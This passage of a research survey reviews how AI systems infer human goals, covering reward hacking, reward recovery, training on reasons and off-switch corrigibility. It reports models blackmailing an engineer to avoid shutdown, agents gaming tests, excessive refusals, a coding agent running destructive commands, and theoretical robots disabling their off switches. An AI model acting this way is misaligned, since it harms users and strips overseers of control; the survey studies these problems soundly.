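| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

Standard training made both models worse at following instructions, a clear example of reward hacking. SignCert-PO avoided this. Its advantage was largest where the reward model was small or had little data. It had no advantage with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, where another cautious method reached 78.3%. When the penalty for drift was set very low, SignCert-PO also failed to prevent a collapse in quality.

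The ensemble results seem to count against the theory. Hahami and colleagues recommend subtracting a multiple of the variance as a default, but on summaries this rule did worse than no caution at all. The test was imperfect, because the ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model, and the researchers tuned the multiple instead of deriving it from τ. Another AI model judged all the results and had also supplied the training comparisons, so the experiment used no human preferences.

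Like inverse reward design, these methods treat the reward they have as an imperfect guide to the intended one and act cautiously where the two might differ. But they have no model of the designer. Inverse reward design infers which goals would have led Alice to write this reward, given the map she had in mind. The developers of a chatbot make similar choices. They pick the questions for which people compare answers, write the guidelines, and accept a reward model because the behaviour it produced in their tests looked good. Their acceptance is evidence about questions like the ones they tested and very little else. An ensemble can't use that evidence, because the disagreement among its models reflects differences between training runs rather than what anyone was trying to achieve.

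### A prompt is a proxy too

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that the prompt a user gives a model is a proxy for the user's intent, just as a proxy reward stands in for the true one. The intent includes requirements the user never mentioned, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they had already rejected. The paper therefore counts an agent as reward hacking if it satisfies the words of the prompt but violates the intent, even though it isn't being trained at the time.

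They borrow a classification of the ways a proxy can fail. Someone who asks an agent to make a program fast may get fast code that is impossible to maintain, because speed goes with good engineering only until someone optimises hard for it. A request to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, may produce tests that run every line without checking the results. Or the agent may read the file used to grade its work and copy the expected answers.

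Belenky and colleagues suggest working backward from such cases to find what the task left unspecified that made the hack the best response to its wording. They propose to label a collection of recorded hacks in this way but haven't yet done so. These hacks may differ from the failures ordinary users meet, because the agents' prompts had an added passage encouraging them to hack.

The argument also stops short of inverse reward design, since it describes the gap between prompt and intent but gives no way to infer the intent from the prompt. That would require an observation model of the user, which gives the probability that someone with a particular intent would write a particular prompt. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make the tests pass. Of the people who might say this, 90% want working software and 10% just want the error messages to go away. If 60% of the first group would use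 those words, and only 30% of the second because the rest would add that any fix will do, then the probability that she wants working software rises to 95%. Sumers and colleagues built a listener model that makes this kind of inference from advice about mushrooms. For a coding agent, someone would have to find out what people say when they want different things, and what they were picturing when they said it. If the programmer was picturing the agent repairing her code, her prompt is almost no evidence about whether it may delete a test.

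### Principles behind old comparisons

Developers already own large collections of comparisons without explanations. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to summarise such a collection as a short list of principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, known as a constitution. The inverse problem is to find the list that best reproduces judgements people have already made. Their method has five steps:

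1. A language model sees two answers and which of them won, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which answer the principle favours, or that it doesn't apply.
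5. The method discards principles that mislead more often than they help, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

The researchers gave the list of principles to a language model and asked it to predict choices on new pairs. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that people had judged, the list made little difference because the model, GPT-4o, already shared most of the judges' preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every judgement and drew new principles from the reversed choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles drawn from 65 pairs. When they used 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

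These numbers show that a few sentences can contain information about a set of choices, but they can't show that the sentences state anyone's reasons. When the researchers reversed the data by swapping winners and losers, the method still found principles that predicted the swapped results, even though nobody had chosen those answers for any reason.

Findeis and colleagues say that they don't show causality, and that several different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. A written principle can therefore reflect the same causal confusion as a learned reward. Suppose people always choose the more complete answer, and in 80% of pairs it is also the longer one. The principle "choose the longer answer" will then predict their choices 80% of the time, although nobody cares about length.

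A principle that only correlates with people's choices can still be worth knowing. Findeis and colleagues measured how well some suspicious principles predicted those choices across about 13,000 comparisons from three sources.

| Principle: choose the answer that … | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
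| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The figures cover only the pairs to which a principle applied. The principle about length applied to nearly all pairs in the last two collections, whereas the one about numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs in the first. A reward model trained on these data could learn to favour lists whether or not anyone chose a response because it had one. The finding is therefore a useful warning to the model's developers, but a poor basis for telling a chatbot that people want lists.

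The same caution applies to looking for reasons inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network to split the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common. One feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect. The method then sorts features by whether their activity rises or falls with human preference, which is again a correlation.

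### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models to find out what their training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to produce less toxic text, using a known reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored harmless text from the trained model above toxic text from the original one. The recovered reward function classified new sentences correctly 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

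Training fresh models on the recovered rewards worked about as well as training on the original. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. However, the researchers had sorted the examples into toxic and harmless before the search began, so they supplied the distinction the method was meant to find. A developer who didn't know what a model's training had rewarded couldn't sort the examples this way.

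Joselowitz and colleagues also met a problem known since Ng and Russell, that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Their search produced 60 reward functions, one after each round of training. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different rewards, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because a developer can choose among them. But the model's behaviour fits all eight, so the developer has to rely on their own judgement to choose.

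Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, don't sort the text first. They collect answers to the same prompts from a model before and after its training, and teach a network to pick the later model's answer out of a group of five. This works because, in theory, training with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

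Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 8% and that of another from 1% to 2%. If τ is 1, the first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by ln 8 − ln 2, or about 1.39.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer a person's goal without assumptions about how the person decides. Their argument is much weaker for language models, because developers know the model's starting point and the training rule, which supply most of what is missing in the human case. The rule is still an idealisation, since real training stops short of the best possible model.

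Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with each of five known reward models. The recovered reward agreed with the known one on 84% to 88% of pairs. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards and had GPT-4 compare them with the originals. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

The researchers then split the recovered reward into features and compared how active each feature was on known examples of reward hacking with how active it usually was. For a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features stood out, including ones for restating the same point and adding needless caveats. Another model had learned to refuse too many requests. When the researchers trained it further with a penalty on the suspicious features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while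 correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. They needed about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the features, so the method helps most with faults that someone has already noticed.

These methods recover only the proxy reward used in training. If the people who compared answers were misled by confident prose, the training rewarded confident prose, and a perfect reconstruction would show that. Developers can compare the reconstruction with their intentions, but they still have to supply those intentions.

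### Training on reasons

Developers can also write the reasons themselves and train a model on them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. Others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to such temptations in 22% of trials on average.

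The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation. They then produced new responses with an extra instruction, such as to weigh ethical obligations and be open about doubts, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still resisted, but it was more likely to explain its values. In a third approach, a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

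| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test, even though the advice resembled the test the least. It also led to the best behaviour on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training didn't include such dilemmas.

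Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. By "reasons" they mean the explanations the user sees, not hidden reasoning. A language model wrote these as normative reasons, to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Nobody was explaining a choice they had already made, so the worry that people misreport their own motives doesn't apply. For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about whether a reward model would learn more from people's explanations of their preferences.

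It is also unclear how much of the gain came from simply including reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. The earlier drafts presumably also gave reasons, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered a great deal, and simply including them may have achieved little. A comparison group trained on equally long but irrelevant explanations would have helped to separate the two effects.

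Models can also learn reasons from ordinary documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution, together with stories that describe an AI character's reasoning as it makes a hard decision. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were aimed at blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic similarly reports that teaching a model the contents of its specification improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

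Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents meant to make it less aligned. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once it had learned to reason at length. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, training on aligned documents gave about the same scores as training on misaligned ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that putting good examples into the training text doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

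Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on reasons generalised better, but they measured its effect mainly on three kinds of fictional dilemma and an automated audit. They acknowledge that a model could pass both and still cause harm in a situation that neither covers.

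## When should a machine act on the inferred goal and not on the order?

If Rob treats Alice's orders as evidence of what she wants, he may conclude that an order is a mistake. For example, she may tell him to turn left when everything else she has done suggests that she wants to go right, or reach for his off switch while he is doing something he thinks she would like. A robot that always obeys doesn't have to decide what to do in these cases, but it will carry out her orders even when they are mistakes.

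### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. Rob, a robot, has a plan and wants whatever is best for Alice, a human, but he doesn't know what the plan is worth to her. He has three options. He can carry out the plan at once, bypassing Alice, for example by disabling his off switch. He can switch himself off, which is worth 0. Or he can defer to Alice by telling her the plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch him off.

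Suppose he thinks it has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

| Rob's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch himself off | – | 0 |
| Defer, if Alice never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer, if Alice errs one time in ten | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) | 4.6 |

Deferring is best because Alice mostly presses the switch when the plan is bad. Her choice between the two trajectories is evidence about her goal, so Rob has a reason to keep the switch working. If she pressed it at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1, and he would do better to switch himself off. With these odds, deferring remains best as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time.

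Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever Rob thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. But the gain shrinks as he becomes surer that the plan is good:

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring, Alice never errs | Deferring, Alice errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
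| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If Alice never errs, the gain from deferring to her falls to zero when Rob is certain. If she errs one time in ten, Rob expects to serve her better by disabling the switch and acting once his certainty rises to just below 95%.

A machine should sometimes act on the inferred goal and not on the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A designer can't settle the question by making a robot doubt everything, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies chooses poorly which plan to propose. In the researchers' simulations, this loss grew with the number of plans available.

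Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can stop a confident machine from deferring. In the example, a machine called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears it or because she is fooling herself, he does better to book without asking.

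Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Under standard assumptions, free information never makes Rob worse off on average, so he should always be willing to hear Alice's answer. But deferring also commits him to following it. If 2% of answers are misleading, after a "no" he would still expect the booking to be worth 2.8, so he would listen to her and book anyway. The game was supposed to make Rob defer even if nobody could write down the right reward. Instead, whether he defers depends on his prior, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard to get right as the reward.

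The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, under the best joint strategy, the machine may then avoid shutdown in some cases, even when the person is perfectly rational. Communication never lowers the expected payoff, but limited communication can make the machine defer less.

### Obedience or inference

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a long series of orders instead of a single decision. In each round, a person orders an action, sometimes by mistake, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. One robot always obeys. Another estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under those weights.

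Suppose Alice prefers tea to coffee but asks for the wrong one 20% of the time. An obedient robot brings her the right drink 80% of the time. After fifty orders, a robot that learns from them can almost certainly infer that she prefers tea, and can bring it even when she asks for coffee. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right prior and the right model of her errors does at least as well on average as an obedient one in every round, and eventually does better if she sometimes errs. The advantage is larger with people who err more, but takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

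Suppose Alice likes tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, but Rob has no feature for time of day. If most of her orders come in the morning, he will conclude that she prefers tea and treat her afternoon orders as slips. In simulations with ten actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Hadfield-Menell adds that such a robot will go on making mistakes indefinitely. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that simply obeyed. If designers are unsure which features matter, it is therefore safer to include too many than too few.

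A wrong β can be less harmful. If the robot acts on the weights that make the orders most probable, a wrong β only rescales those weights and doesn't change what the robot does. A wrong β can change the behavior of the robot that would be optimal with a perfect model, because that robot also balances the orders against its prior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its features are inadequate. A robot that has received only one order and picks the most probable weights should nearly always follow that order, because some set of weights will usually make it the best choice. Rob therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether he would have followed each one if it had been his only order. If he often wouldn't have, he keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. The check wouldn't reveal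 that Rob's features leave out the time of day, though, because each order for tea or coffee makes sense by itself.

### Errors in the machine itself

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot ignores a working shutdown command. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to Alice, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. Alice knows which value the risky action has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

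The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever Alice orders, because that action looks better under every possibility it considers. This leads to disaster in 5% of cases, which lowers her average by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, since the robot calculates no benefit from following it. But if programmers hard-code the robot to obey that command, she can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which brings her average to 0.9.

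That remedy fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which she could shut it down. A large reward for shutting down also makes robots that are working properly shut down. Carey also considers giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. The robot then has no strong preference between shutting down and continuing, so a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

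Carey has a similar objection to the test for missing features. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart. A person keeps ordering the better one, and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test. It then performs the worse action forever, which means that if the better action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

### Fully updated deference

Even a machine with no such faults may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where much of the work on the off-switch game took place. In outline, *Problem of fully updated deference* argues as follows:

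1. Rob defers because Alice knows something about his goal that he doesn't.
2. He can learn it by watching her.
3. Once he has learned all he expects to learn, he has no further reason to defer.
4. If he can foresee this, he already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The numbers from the off-switch game make step 4 plausible. If Rob defers to an Alice who errs one time in ten, his expected value is 4.6. If he could disable the switch, watch her until he knew what the plan was worth, and then decide, it would be 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since in their model the switch is the only source of information.

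Rob can stop deferring with little harm if he has learned the right goal, but his prior may prevent him from ever learning it. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about what people want and tries to learn more, but it will only ever learn which colour they prefer.

Several obvious repairs fail. Designers could make Rob believe that he can't learn his goal by watching Alice, but then he would learn nothing from her pressing the switch either. They could arrange for her behaviour to be fairly good under all of his remaining candidate goals, but he could then probably find something that was even better under all of them. If no observation could settle his doubts, he would act on the average of the candidates, as he would at the lava if he ignored the worst case. *Problem of fully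 updated deference* suggests, only as a direction for research, that a machine would have to believe its conclusions could still be wrong after it had taken all the evidence into account.

One partial reply is that watching people doesn't reveal everything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is among the best under two goals, a machine that sees it can remain uncertain which goal is the true one, even if the person never errs. This is why the robot that saw someone keep to the pavement couldn't be certain that the grass was forbidden. Asking about a particular plan could still tell the two goals apart, so Rob would have a reason to ask Alice about lava even after years of watching her on lawns.

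Another reply is to give Rob a broader set of hypotheses, including one that all the others are wrong. Suppose the others all imply that his plan is good, and he expects Alice to refuse a good plan by mistake 10% of the time. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he has misunderstood her completely, in which case she would refuse half the time. If she refuses once, this probability rises only to about 5%, but if she refuses five times in a row, it rises to 97%. Without the extra hypothesis, he could only have attributed all five refusals to error. This helps when he can propose a plan repeatedly, but not when he overrides a single refusal and the plan can't be undone. It also can't help a robot that fails to recognise a refusal, as in Carey's example.

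### Deference as a separate requirement

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the prior, the reward or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach in an adapted off-switch game. It gives the machine a small set of separate reward functions and penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the rewards have a strict order of priority, and the guarantee of deference doesn't require any uncertainty about what people want. Rob would therefore still defer after learning everything he could about Alice. However, a strict order can mean giving up large benefits, because even a tiny risk to a higher priority outweighs any benefit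 to a lower one. Someone still has to specify correctly what counts as a working switch, though this should be easier than specifying everything Alice values.

In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out a looser form of this requirement for Anthropic's language models. They ask a model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning, mainly because imperfect training may have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it isn't aware of. More evidence about what users want wouldn't remove that reason. The model may still object or decline to take part. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce the behaviour they describe.

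A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people think models should simply follow orders, because a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good.

### Respecting people or overruling them

A machine often has to infer someone's goal just to follow their order. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and fill in missing details while controlling side effects.

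Contradicting an order is harder to justify. Suppose Alice asks Rob to order a cake. From months of her notes about healthy eating, he infers that she would rather not eat it, and he orders fruit. He has interfered with her decision, without her consent, for her own good, which is how *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) defines paternalism. But the paper argues that paternalism is easier to justify when it protects what the person herself values than when it imposes other values on her. It matters whether Alice could recognise the values behind Rob's choice as her own.

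The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a gentler version, in which AI "choice engines" correct for people's biases and steer them towards what they really want, while leaving all the options open. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that such a system is most dangerous if it works, because people will then stop wanting to override it. Rob would also lose evidence, because if Alice accepts everything he suggests, her acceptance no longer shows whether he has understood her.

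The philosopher Jonathan Parry has an objection that applies even if Rob is right about the cake. As LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it, competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control how others use their bodies and property. On this view, knowing what would benefit Alice doesn't by itself entitle Rob to act on it.

An explicit order isn't always a free choice, however. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that someone under coercion may state a decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed over their judgement to a machine may be quite satisfied. It recommends looking at how the person reached the decision, including whether they had real alternatives and could have disagreed. This gives Rob a good reason to offer Alice alternatives, but a much weaker reason to choose for her.

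There is some evidence that assistants decide too much for users when they have information about their preferences. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants with stored notes about a user on 20 scenarios involving a personal choice. Two judges checked whether each answer told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. At most 3% of answers did so when the notes were neutral. The share was higher when the notes suggested that the user liked brief answers, and highest when the researchers had planted a preference in the notes. Because that preference was in the assistant's memory, the user couldn't see why the assistant had made the choice. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring users' motivations, warns of paternalism and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

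Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people should sometimes defer to the machine instead. People who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the machine's advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich recommends that people who recognise this weakness commit in advance to deferring, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. The argument is more convincing when the hard part is judging facts than when it is knowing what Alice wants. But if Alice freely makes such a commitment, Rob has her consent, which he lacked when he ordered the fruit.

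When an order and an inferred goal conflict, Rob can often ask which to follow. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that ask a question only when the expected information gain outweighs the burden of asking. Letting a person decide is most valuable before an irreversible step. But Askell and colleagues warn against asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks.

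An agent that believes a forbidden change would serve the user's goal can propose it and wait for an answer, which is better than making the change and waiting to be corrected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 81 incidents in which users' control over an agent failed. In 36 of them, agents were working without user input at every step, which left users fewer chances to intervene in time. In one case, a coding agent from Replit ran destructive commands on a live system despite repeated instructions not to change anything.
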